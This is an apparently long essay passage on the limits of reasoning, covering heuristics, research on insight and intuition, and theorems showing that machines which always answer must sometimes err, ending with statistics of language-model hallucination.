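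In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule, take the best, by computer on 20 sets of real data, on subjects ranging from school drop-out rates to the fertility of fish. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives a weight to every clue. Each method learned from half of the items in a set, then predicted which of two items in the other half ranked higher. On the half they had learned from, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take the best 75 per cent. On the new items, take the best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent. Take the best used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

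Bias and variance explain this result. Regression must estimate many weights from few examples, so they vary too much from sample to sample. A simple rule has more bias but less variance. The test had no human participants, so it shows that a shortcut can work well, but not that people use it.

But ignoring information isn't always the best way to reduce variance. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take the best is an extreme version of a more general method, which can also give weak clues a small weight instead of none. Intermediate versions usually predicted best. In the restaurant example, too, the midpoint does better than ignoring the reviews.

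### The best use of limited computation

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, who set out their approach most fully in 2020, explain many human errors by the time and effort that thinking takes. They call a method "resource-rational" if it makes the best use of the time and computing power available, even if someone with more of both could do better.

Suppose you have to answer a yes-or-no question, and each thing you recall about it has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer. If you recall three things and go with the majority, you will be right about 78 per cent of the time, and with five you will be right about 84 per cent. Now suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each act of recall costs 0.05. The expected values are:

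- one recollection: 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65
- three recollections: 0.78 − 0.15 = 0.63
- five recollections: 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

The best policy is to answer after one recollection, which gives a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. If each recollection lowered the score by only 0.01, five would be better than one, scoring about 0.79 rather than 0.69.

Lieder and Griffiths applied this idea to anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a starting number. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, participants watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. On the resource-rational account, people adjust a starting number step by step and stop when another step would improve the estimate too little to justify the effort.

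In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments on numerical estimates. They varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately, and let participants take as long as they liked. People adjusted further from the starting number when errors cost more, and less far when time cost more. This happened whether they had chosen the starting number themselves or the experimenters had provided it.

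These experiments support fallibility by limits, because people gave up accuracy to save time in roughly the way the theory predicts. But the time it takes to adjust doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect. The choice of starting point may be another human quirk.

A theory of this kind can also become too flexible. If researchers can choose the penalties for time and effort after seeing the results, they can explain almost any mistake as the best use of limited resources. The tests are strongest when experimenters set those penalties in advance.

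The philosopher Arnon Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, considers two defenses of the claim that the mind is rational. He thinks the first, that the mind approximates ideal probabilistic reasoning, is mistaken, and he describes the second, that it is rational given its limited resources, as a retreat. A resource-rational answer may be the best a person could manage in the time, but someone who relies on it still needs to know how often such answers are wrong.

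## How often human insights are right, from Poincaré to recent experiments

Some quick answers come with a strong feeling of certainty. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1854–1912) described this feeling in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist, then discovered that it did. Later, as he stepped onto a bus during an excursion, it suddenly struck him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to check the idea but felt completely certain of it, and he verified it when he got home. Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* quotes another example. After failing to make progress on some questions in arithmetic, Poincaré went to the seaside in disgust, and an important idea about them came to him on a morning walk.

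Both ideas were right, but Poincaré warned that the feeling of certainty can be just as vivid when the idea is false. In those cases he found the mistake only when he tried to write out the proof. He noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed, half asleep.

Poincaré didn't count how often his insights failed, and stories about famous discoveries leave out most of the failures. Psychologists have tried to measure the failure rate by giving people many small puzzles.

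### Insight against analysis

*Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments, each with a different type of puzzle. In one, participants saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a fourth that makes a compound with each ("apple"). In another, they had to recognise an object in a scrambled picture. The other two used puzzles with both verbal and visual elements.

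Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* describes experiments with 50 to 180 puzzles each and a limit of 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they had the answer, said it aloud, and then reported whether it had come to them by insight or by conscious, step-by-step analysis. On the word puzzles, 94 per cent of the insight answers were right, compared with 78 per cent of the analytic ones. On the picture puzzles, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent.

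These percentages leave out unanswered puzzles, which can make cautious people look better at solving puzzles than they are. Suppose two people each solve 60 out of 100 puzzles. The first leaves the other 40 blank, so all her answers are right. The second guesses at the other 40 and gets 4 of them, so only 64 per cent of his answers are right, although he has more correct answers than she does.

Salvi and colleagues think something like this explains much of their result. They propose that an insight reaches consciousness only when the unconscious work behind it is complete, so a person who runs out of time has no answer to give. Someone working step by step has a partial answer at every stage and can offer it as a guess. As this account predicts, the ratio of wrong answers to missed deadlines was higher when people used analysis.

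The timing of the mistakes also supports this explanation. On the word puzzles, 34 per cent of answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of earlier ones. On the picture puzzles, 72 per cent of these late answers were wrong. Most of the late mistakes came from analysis. Insight's advantage may therefore come partly from people not answering when they have no insight, and it might be smaller without a deadline or with a penalty for wrong answers.

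Other researchers have found the same advantage, but with very different success rates. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave more than 400 people three kinds of word puzzle. The first kind used compound words, as in the "apple" example.

| Study and puzzle | Insight answers right | Analytic answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, compound words | 94% | 78% |
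| Salvi and colleagues, pictures | 78% | 42% |
| Ellis and colleagues, compound words | 63% | 38% |
| Ellis and colleagues, TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| Ellis and colleagues, LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Insight did better than analysis in every row, but most insights on the TriBond puzzles were wrong. Even on the same type of puzzle, insight's success rate was 94 per cent in one study and 63 per cent in the other, so we can't apply a single rate to new problems. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, also note that insight's advantage varies widely between studies and that one attempt to reproduce it with visual and spatial puzzles failed.

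### What the feeling responds to

Part of insight's accuracy advantage may come from how psychologists define it. They typically tell participants that in an insight, or "Aha!" moment, the answer comes all at once and they feel fairly confident without checking it. Participants who follow this definition will tend to label their confident answers as insights and their doubtful ones as non-insights. The insights could then be more accurate just because people are often right when they feel confident.

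People may also have an Aha! feeling because an answer came easily. Wiley and Miller (2026) tested this in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* with 377 students and four puzzles about moving coins or matchsticks. In one, the students had to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. They wrote down the first move they thought of, tried to solve the puzzle, and then rated their Aha! feeling from 1 to 5. On the coin puzzle, the average rating was 3.60 for right answers and 2.25 for wrong ones.

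The Aha! feeling was strongest among students whose first move was already right, not among those who started with a wrong move and then found the answer. This counts against psychologists' traditional view that an Aha! marks the moment when a person who was stuck suddenly sees the problem differently. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer the feeling partly from the ease and pleasure of finding an answer, though they admit that some students may have changed their view of the problem before writing down a move.

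In *Intuitive Insight*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) found that people often think of the right answer to a compound-word puzzle almost immediately. Participants had to answer within eight seconds in one experiment and six in another, while also remembering a pattern of crosses in a grid. They could then think for as long as they liked and answer again. When the second answer was right, the first usually had been too. But even the second answers were right only about two-thirds of the time.

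The Aha! feeling can be useful without coming from a special way of thinking. Easy puzzles produce quick answers, which are more often right, and people feel more certain of them. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, found that Aha! feelings also went with right answers on ordinary problems that psychologists don't think require insight.

### False insights

If ease and pleasure can produce the feeling, they can also produce it for a wrong answer. In 1986 the psychologist Janet Metcalfe asked people to report at intervals how close they felt to a solution. The reports jumped suddenly just before 76 per cent of right answers, but also before 52 per cent of wrong ones. If an answer had an even chance of being right, learning that it had come suddenly would raise that chance only to

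0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.52) = 59 per cent

Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, used films of magic tricks to study wrong answers more closely. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) describe a trick of this kind in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*. A magician takes a ball from under a cup, and the ball vanishes and then reappears under the cup. The trick uses two identical balls, which a person may realise in a flash or work out step by step.

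Danek and Wiley asked 70 students to explain how such tricks were done and to rate the Aha! feeling that came with each answer from 0 to 100. They encouraged the students to answer even when unsure, and never told them whether their answers were right. The students gave 654 right answers and 1,124 wrong ones. Right answers had an average rating of 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, so the feeling was somewhat informative. But 417 of the wrong answers were rated above the average for right answers.

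Because wrong answers were so common, even answers with a strong Aha! may have been wrong more than half the time. If about half of the right answers had an Aha! stronger than the average for right answers, then about 327 right answers and 417 wrong ones came with a strong Aha!. Such answers would have been right only 44 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for all answers. On easier problems, a strong Aha! could be much more reliable.

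The feeling also differed slightly between right and wrong answers. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty were linked to an Aha! in both cases, but relief was linked to it only for right answers and surprise only for wrong ones. These are averages over many answers, and the difference is probably too small to help anyone judge a single idea.

Researchers can also create false insights. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022), participants studied a list of related words and then solved anagrams. Some of the anagrams closely resembled a word that was related to the list but not on it. In an invented example, someone who has just read "snow", "ice" and "winter" may unscramble "dlog" as "cold", although the letters spell "gold". Participants often had an Aha! feeling about such mistakes, though it was weaker than for right answers.

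Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed in 2020 that the Aha! feeling from solving a puzzle can also make a claim other than the puzzle's answer seem true. They gave 300 people statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals", sometimes with a key word scrambled, and asked how likely each statement was to be true. According to MindBlog (2021), people rated statements as more likely to be true when they had solved an anagram in them, even when the statements were false. The effect was largest when solving the anagram had caused an Aha! feeling.

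Unscrambling the word "lithium" provides no evidence about how light the metal is, so this mistake looks like another human quirk, like anchoring. A follow-up found the same effect for statements about how the world works, and a replication confirmed it. But the British Psychological Society reports that the effect disappeared when people solved the anagram by itself and saw the statement ten seconds later.

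Laukkonen and his colleagues think people use the feeling of insight as a shortcut for judging new ideas. This shortcut works well when the knowledge behind an idea is sound, but not when that knowledge is wrong or when something irrelevant caused the feeling.

An Aha! feeling may also make people worse at checking their answers. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants compared their own answers with the correct ones and sometimes marked a wrong answer as right. Their average Aha! rating was 3.29 for the wrong answers they marked as right and 2.44 for those they marked as wrong. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the mismarking, since some wrong answers may have been close enough to the correct one to cause both. If the feeling did cause it, people would be checking least carefully when they felt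 most sure.

### Insights after six months

Findings from puzzles solved in seconds may not apply to discoveries that take years. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the diaries of 45 physicists and 53 professional writers. Every evening for two weeks, the participants had described their most creative idea of the day, rated its creativity on a seven-point scale, and noted whether it had felt like an Aha! moment. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

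At first, the writers rated their Aha! ideas 5.07 on average and their other ideas 3.95. After six months the averages were 4.59 and 4.33, so most of the difference had gone. The physicists' average ratings rose for both kinds of idea, from 3.98 to 4.45 for Aha! ideas and from 3.16 to 3.80 for the others, so most of the difference remained.

McGuinness and colleagues explain this by the kind of problem each group faces. A physicist often looks for a single right answer and can test an idea against what is already known, whereas a writer has many acceptable choices and no test to apply that day. But mood might also explain the writers' ratings. A good mood might make someone both call an idea an Aha! and rate it highly, and the rating would then fall when the mood passed, even if the Aha! feeling itself had not raised it.

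The researchers also ran a laboratory study in which 100 people solved compound-word puzzles and thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Stronger Aha! experiences accompanied better answers on both tasks. On the unusual-uses task, however, the strength of the Aha! predicted people's ratings of their own ideas much better than independent judges' ratings. None of this measures how often physicists' insights are true, because the diaries recorded only how creative the physicists thought their ideas were.

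### Variation and selection

Poincaré had his own explanation of why false ideas can feel right. He thought the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas, and a sense of mathematical elegance lets only a few into consciousness. He noticed that his false insights would almost always have been elegant if they had been true. A sense of elegance can therefore narrow the search, but the ideas it selects still need to be proved.

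The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew on Poincaré's essay in 1960 for a general theory of discovery. He argued that every gain in knowledge requires three things:

1. a way to produce variations, such as new ideas;
2. a consistent way to select among them;
3. a way to keep and reproduce the ones that pass.

This is how natural selection works, with genetic mutations as the variations and survival as the test. Campbell called the variation "blind", meaning that nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed. Blind variation need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole sky in a regular pattern is blind in his sense, because it isn't aimed at a ship or aircraft that the operator already knows about. Much of the trial and error can take place in thought, where a failure does less harm than it would in the world.

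Critics object that experts don't search blindly. A chemist trying to make a new drug ignores almost every possible molecule, and Peirce's guessing instinct would narrow a search in the same way. Campbell accepted that people use such shortcuts but thought they came from earlier rounds of variation and selection. Chemists know which molecules to ignore from past experiments, many of which failed. On this view, existing knowledge reduces the number of errors, but any step beyond it is still blind.

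Campbell's argument implies that discoverers must make failed attempts, but a strict checker could still stop them from asserting anything false. We can rarely count the failed attempts of human discoverers, because most rejected ideas leave no record, whereas the developers of an AI system can log every candidate it tries.

### Hits and misses over a career

Published work does leave a record. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who developed Campbell's theory, studied the careers of ten famous composers in 1977 and ten distinguished psychologists in 1985. He compared the number of major works that each person produced in different periods of life with their total output. People produced more major works in their productive periods, but the proportion of major works showed no steady rise or fall with age. He called this the equal-odds rule:

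expected major works = success rate × total works

If the success rate is 10 per cent, a scientist who publishes 40 papers can expect 4 major ones and 36 others, while one who publishes 200 can expect 20 and 180. The scientist with more successes therefore also has more failures. Simonton's explanation is that creative people can't tell beforehand which of their works will succeed. If they could learn to tell, they would stop producing the weak ones and their success rate would rise with experience.

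But a minor work need not contain any mistakes. Simonton judged a work's success by measures such as how often musicians perform it or other scientists cite it, so a correct proof counts as a failure if nobody cites it, and a false theory can count as a success if it is influential. The rule describes how often people produce important work, which is weak evidence of how often they are wrong.

Later studies suggest that the rate isn't strictly constant between people or within a career. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in their career, which supports Simonton's rule for individuals. However, they could explain the citation records only by giving each scientist a personal factor, Q, that multiplies the effect of luck. Two scientists who publish the same number of papers can therefore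 expect very different numbers of major ones.

Lu Liu, Dashun Wang and colleagues found in 2018 that success also comes in bursts. About 90 per cent of the scientists they studied had at least one "hot streak", a period of roughly four years in which their papers had unusually high impact. The scientists didn't publish more during these periods, so their success rate must have gone up. The psychologist Aaron Kozbelt found that some great composers tended to produce a higher proportion of major works as their careers went on, as we would expect if they were learning from experience.

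Equal odds therefore seems to be only a useful approximation. Skill can raise a person's success rate, and that rate can change over time. But nobody in these studies had a success rate close to 100 per cent.

### When to trust an intuition

If success rates differ so much, we need some way to tell whose intuitions to trust, and about what. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied its successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

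1. The environment must be regular enough to contain clues to what is happening or about to happen.
2. The person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those clues.

They treat intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a pattern from memory, which supplies the answer, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to explain how. Researchers have estimated that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that newborns had dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but interviewers eventually identified the signs, some of which were new to the medical literature.

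Klein's research on fire commanders shows how intuition and checking can work together. Before acting, a commander usually thought of only one plan, based on experience, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If the plan had a flaw, the commander changed it or moved on to another.

Where either condition is missing, experience can increase confidence without improving accuracy. Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can develop a reliable feeling for how a particular share will perform, because the price would already reflect any useful clue in the public information. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. One doctor in the early twentieth century often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He was often right, because he examined their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

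Even when both conditions hold, intuition is fallible. A skilled poker player plays in a regular environment and gets plenty of practice, but still loses many hands. We can use the conditions to judge when a person can learn to do better than chance, but not to predict how often they will be right.

We can't tell from a feeling of certainty whether the conditions hold. As an officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell a skilled intuition from a bad one by how it feels, so we should judge an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

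People also don't always check their answers, even when checking would take only seconds. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half of the students at top American universities such as MIT gave the wrong answer, as did as many as 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones.

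Expertise can also be narrow. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and an experienced firefighter may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper whose supports have lost their heat protection. This matters for discovery, which always involves something new. Poincaré worked in a very regular field and learned whether an insight was right whenever he tried to prove it, so he had good reason to trust his feeling about which ideas to pursue. He had less reason to trust it about a kind of function nobody had studied before.

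## Proofs that a machine which always answers must sometimes err, since 2024

Experiments can measure how often people's insights fail, but only a proof could show that every intelligent system must make mistakes. Turing's generation proved that a machine facing certain questions must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. Two recent theorems go further. According to one, a machine that always answers must make mistakes even on problems that a more specialised machine could always solve. According to the other, a machine that never makes a false claim, and that people trust, must fail on some questions those people find easy.

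### The dosage problem

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, use the example of a patient called Jen, who has two chemotherapy treatments. They deliver a1 and a2 units per second, and she needs a total dose of 1. The problem is to choose the durations x1 and x2 that make x1 + x2 as small as possible when

a1·x1 + a2·x2 = 1

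Suppose the rates are 1/10 and 1/2. The first treatment alone would take 10 seconds and the second 2, so the answer is to use only the second, for 2 seconds. The same holds whenever one treatment is faster: the answer is to use only that one. If both rates are 1/2, any division of the 2 seconds between them is equally good.

This is easy when the question gives the rates as fractions. But the paradox depends on questions that describe each rate by a computer program, an idea from Turing's 1936 paper. Given any whole number n, the program prints a fraction within 2^(−n) of the rate. Different programs can describe the same number, so every dosage problem has infinitely many wordings. An answer is right if it is within 1/10 of a best one. Bastounis and colleagues say a machine reasons consistently if it always answers and is never right about one wording of a problem but wrong about another.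 "I don't know" counts as an answer, but not as a wrong one.

### Why near-ties defeat a machine that always answers

Suppose both programs print 1/2 for every n from 1 to 1,000. The rates could be equal, or either could be slightly higher. If the first is higher, Jen should have about 2 seconds of the first treatment and none of the second, and if the second is higher, the reverse. Running the programs for larger n will eventually reveal any difference, but if the rates are equal, a machine could go on comparing them forever. A machine that has to choose a treatment must therefore stop at some point and make a leap, like expecting 32 regions after counting the regions in five circles.

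A clever machine might avoid the wait by reading the programs and working out what they will print. To show that this can't always succeed, Bastounis and colleagues construct programs that run the machine itself. In a simplified version, A is any machine that always chooses durations, and we write a dosage question whose programs do the following for each n:

1. They run A on this same question for n steps.
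2. If A hasn't answered yet, they print 1/2 for both rates.
3. If A answered at step t and gave more time to the second treatment, they print 1/2 + 2^(−t) for the first rate and 1/2 for the second.
4. If A gave any other answer at step t, they print 1/2 for the first rate and 1/2 + 2^(−t) for the second.

Suppose A recommends the second treatment at step 40. The first treatment then turns out to be faster, so A is wrong. If A had recommended the first, the second would have been faster. The programs are allowed to print 1/2 before step 40 because 1/2 is close enough to 1/2 + 2^(−40) at each of those levels of precision.

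A faster computer or more memory wouldn't help, because the programs wait for as long as A takes. A must also fail on infinitely many questions. If it failed on only finitely many, we could add the right answers to its program, and the new machine would never be wrong, which the same argument rules out.

### The five parts of the paradox

The full theorem has five parts:

1. If each problem comes in only one wording, some machine solves them all.
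2. A machine that accepts every wording and always chooses an answer will be wrong infinitely often.
3. A checker that always gives a verdict on that machine's answers will also be wrong infinitely often, even if it has a correct answer for comparison. Tossing coins can't give a checker a better than 50 per cent chance of being right on every question.
4. For some question, a machine can give a right answer that no machine can prove right.
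5. There is a machine that accepts every wording and is never wrong, because it can output "I don't know".

The specialised machine in part 1 is possible because only one problem in the collection is a tie. The machine stores an answer to the one wording of the tie that it will receive. For every other problem, it computes the rates more and more precisely until one is clearly higher. If it received a different wording of the tie, it might run forever, but it wouldn't give a false answer.

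Checking is hard because a question can have several right answers. Suppose A recommends the first treatment, and we know from a reliable source that using only the second is a right answer. A is also right if the rates are equal, and wrong otherwise. The checker therefore has to know whether the rates are exactly equal, which was the original difficulty.

To see why coin tosses don't help, suppose a checker had a better than 50 per cent chance of being right on every question. We could run it with every possible sequence of tosses, starting with the shortest, until one verdict accounted for more than half the total probability. That verdict would have to be right, since the wrong one has less than half. We would then have a checker that was always right, which is impossible.

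Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure", and is either certain or no better than a coin toss. This seems too strong, because the proof concerns a chance of success that holds on every question. Suppose a checker is right about 999 of every 1,000 questions that people ask and always wrong about the other one. It has no chance of success on that one, but we could still be 99.9 per cent sure of its verdict on a question picked at random from those people ask. Trying every sequence of tosses may also be impractical, since 100 tosses have 2^100 possible sequences.

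We can see why some right answers have no proof by changing the example. Instead of running A, the programs search for a proof, from the standard axioms of mathematics, that some particular answer is right. If they find one, they change the rates to make that answer wrong. If the axioms are consistent, the programs never find such a proof, because it would lead to a contradiction. The rates therefore stay equal and every division of the 2 seconds is right, but nobody can prove from those axioms that any particular division is right.

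The machine that is never wrong works within a time limit that the user chooses. It keeps improving its approximations of the two rates and answers once they differ by more than rounding could explain. For rates of 1/10 and 1/2, approximations within 1/16 are enough, because they differ by at least 0.275, whereas approximations of two equal rates could differ by at most 0.125. If time runs out first, the machine outputs "I don't know".

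With enough time, this machine solves every problem except the tie. A machine that sets its own time limit and is never wrong must sometimes give up on a question it could have answered with more time. If it always finished, was never wrong and abstained only on ties, we could replace each "I don't know" with any division of the 2 seconds and get a machine that always answered correctly, which is impossible.

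### Objections to the paradox

Bastounis and colleagues summarise their result as "with human-like intelligence comes human-like fallibility". But they count being unable to answer as a kind of fallibility, so even their machine that is never wrong is fallible. They have proved only that a consistent reasoner must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer.

They also argue that an AI with human-level intelligence would have to reason consistently, because people do. But people often reason inconsistently, as their answers to different wordings of the Linda problem show. A person also couldn't always tell whether two programs will print the same numbers forever.

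The mistakes in the dosage example are also harmless. If A answers at step 40 and chooses the slower treatment, Jen loses less than four trillionths of a second. This still counts as a mistake because the proof compares the durations A chose with the best ones, not the total times. If we judged A by total time, it could always answer well enough by computing the rates precisely and choosing whichever treatment seemed faster.

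The failing question can be extremely long, because it contains A's own program plus up to 3,300 characters of MATLAB code. For a language model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, that is about two trillion characters, which would take a person about 2,500 years to read at 25 characters a second. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs to include only the part of the program that does arithmetic. They add that a human-level AI can't refuse long questions, since a person with a scroll bar can find the last digit of a number of any length. But a neural network may have no separate part for arithmetic, and a person can find the last digit without reading the others.

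They also report that ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude each solved one dosage problem and failed on another. These 2024 examples are weak evidence for the theorem, because chatbots can fail at arithmetic for many other reasons.

In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, Hansen (2026), one of the mathematicians behind the paradox, claimed that superintelligence is impossible without an "indeterminacy function", which determines when an AI is correct and when it can't answer with complete confidence. Hansen also said that no modern chatbot has one. The theorem doesn't support the claim about superintelligence. An AI that was wrong only about questions containing its own program would have no such function, but it could still surpass people at everything else.

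In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, the software researcher Ravikumar (2026) accepts the theorem but notes that current language models don't strictly belong to the class of machines it describes. Ravikumar also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from abstaining when confidence is low, refusing for safety reasons, or giving a partial answer. A chatbot that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent may make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't get the theorem's guarantee of never being wrong.

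### The cost of abstaining

Since a machine that never answers is useless, it matters how many questions a machine can answer without risking a mistake. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers statements in arithmetic, which may be provable from a given set of axioms, disprovable, or neither. Imamura uses a classical theorem to show that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. If such a program is never wrong, it must abstain on some statements that could be proved or disproved.

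A program that need not finish can avoid these errors. Like the machine in Turing's radio talk, it can run forever when it finds neither a proof nor a disproof. But while it runs, we can never tell whether it is about to answer.

The limit also disappears in simpler subjects. If arithmetic has addition but no multiplication, for example, a program can in principle settle every statement.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

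The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, found another cost of never being wrong. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but any answer it gives must be right.
- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

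They prove that no system can have all three. Their main example is a system, A, that judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest case, A always finishes and gives the same output each time. We can then write a program, G, that works as follows:

1. G asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A outputs "yes", G loops forever.
3. If A outputs anything else, including "don't know", G stops.

If A output "yes", G would loop forever and A's answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never outputs "yes", so G always stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof, but A can't give the same answer without making it false. Because A fails on a problem that people can solve, it doesn't have human-level reasoning.

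Giving up any one of the properties removes the contradiction. If A isn't accurate, it can wrongly output "yes". Unless people assume that A is accurate, they have no proof that G stops. If A doesn't need to match people on every problem, it can output "don't know".

The full proof also covers systems that never finish or that answer partly at random. Here G takes a complete record of one of A's computations as its input, instead of waiting for A. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving some program P, G runs P on P's own text and that record, then puts "Not" in front of the result. If A had any chance of approving G, running G on its own text and the record of that approval would have to produce its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

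In another version, A has to judge whether a program will stop within T steps, and the program stops only if A outputs "no". A is wrong if it outputs "yes", because the program then doesn't stop, or if it outputs "no" well before the deadline, because the program then stops in time. An accurate A must therefore abstain unless it runs for almost T steps, even if T is a trillion. But people who trust A can see at once that the program won't stop in time, since that would require A to output a wrong "no". Panigrahy and Sharan extend the basic argument to other properties, including whether a program ever does something harmful.

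The argument resembles Lucas's, but people have to assume only that A is accurate, not that their own reasoning is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than every machine.

A person can be in the same position as A. A program could ask Alice whether it always stops, and loop forever if she types "yes". If Alice always replies and never makes a false claim, she can't type "yes", but a friend who trusts her can see that the program will stop. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Alice doesn't have human-level reasoning either. A second AI that assumed A was accurate could solve the problem about G. Developers could also build a new version of A that solves it, but someone could then write a new G, as with the halting tester.

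The result also assumes that trust is all or nothing. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that A is accurate has good reason to think that G stops, but no proof. Most people probably trust experts, instruments and software in this weaker way.

### A version for calibrated systems

Never being wrong is a strict requirement, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that only need to be calibrated. If such a system outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p.

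The proof uses a program, R, that repeatedly runs A on the question of whether R halts, until it has determined with 99 per cent confidence whether A outputs "halts" more than half the time. If A does, R loops forever, and otherwise R stops.

| A's chance of outputting "halts" | R's chance of halting | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | No |
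| More than 0 but less than 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Yes, if it abstains |

When the chance is exactly 0.5, R usually runs forever because it can't determine which side of 0.5 A is on. A calibrated system can therefore never output "halts", although R almost certainly does.

Ordinary calibration is less demanding than Panigrahy and Sharan's condition, which has to hold for every question separately. Calibration only has to hold on average over many answers, so a system could fail on R and still be well calibrated over a million other questions.

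### Worst cases and ordinary questions

These proofs show that certain failures exist, not that they are common. For any finite exam, a machine with the answers stored in it would get every question right. Such a theorem therefore can't set a minimum error rate for the questions that doctors or engineers actually ask. Imamura makes a similar point about estimating how often real systems hallucinate.

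Another theorem from 2024 has even less to do with ordinary questions. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that hallucination is inevitable for any set of language models that a program can list. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), they construct a set of "true" answers that contradicts every model on the list. If the first model answers "yes" to some question, for example, they make "no" the true answer. The proof is valid, but the facts of medicine and history don't depend on how language models answer.

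Worst cases matter more when someone is looking for them. An attacker with a copy of a system's program could design a question to make it fail, though there may be much easier attacks. Panigrahy and Sharan also suggest that questions about programs that call the system itself may become plausible as AI systems grow more general.

The proofs of the paradox and of Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem apply to uninventive machines as well as inventive ones. Choosing between two treatments, for instance, doesn't require a new idea. The proofs therefore don't support Turing's suggestion that the danger of making mistakes comes with the power to find new methods.

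## Error, guessing and breadth in language models, since 2024

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce plausible but false statements called hallucinations. A statistical argument gives a rate for these errors, at least for one kind of fact, whereas proofs about worst cases can't show how often a machine will fail on ordinary questions.

### Predicting text and stating facts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous collection of documents so that it gives high probability to similar text. This produces a base model. In the second stage, called post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

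Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, explain why a base model would write some falsehoods even if every training document were true. Many people post about what they had for lunch, so a good predictor of text must give some probability to new posts with combinations of names, restaurants and sandwiches that it has never seen. When developers use the predictor to write, it will produce such posts. Nearly all of them will be false, because the model has no information about which of the countless possible lunches took place.

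### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how often this should happen. Suppose a base model has everyone's name and learns birthdays from 1,000 true statements drawn at random from a much larger supply. The birthdays of 100 famous people appear eight times each, and those of 200 obscure people once each. How likely is the next statement from the same supply to be about somebody new?

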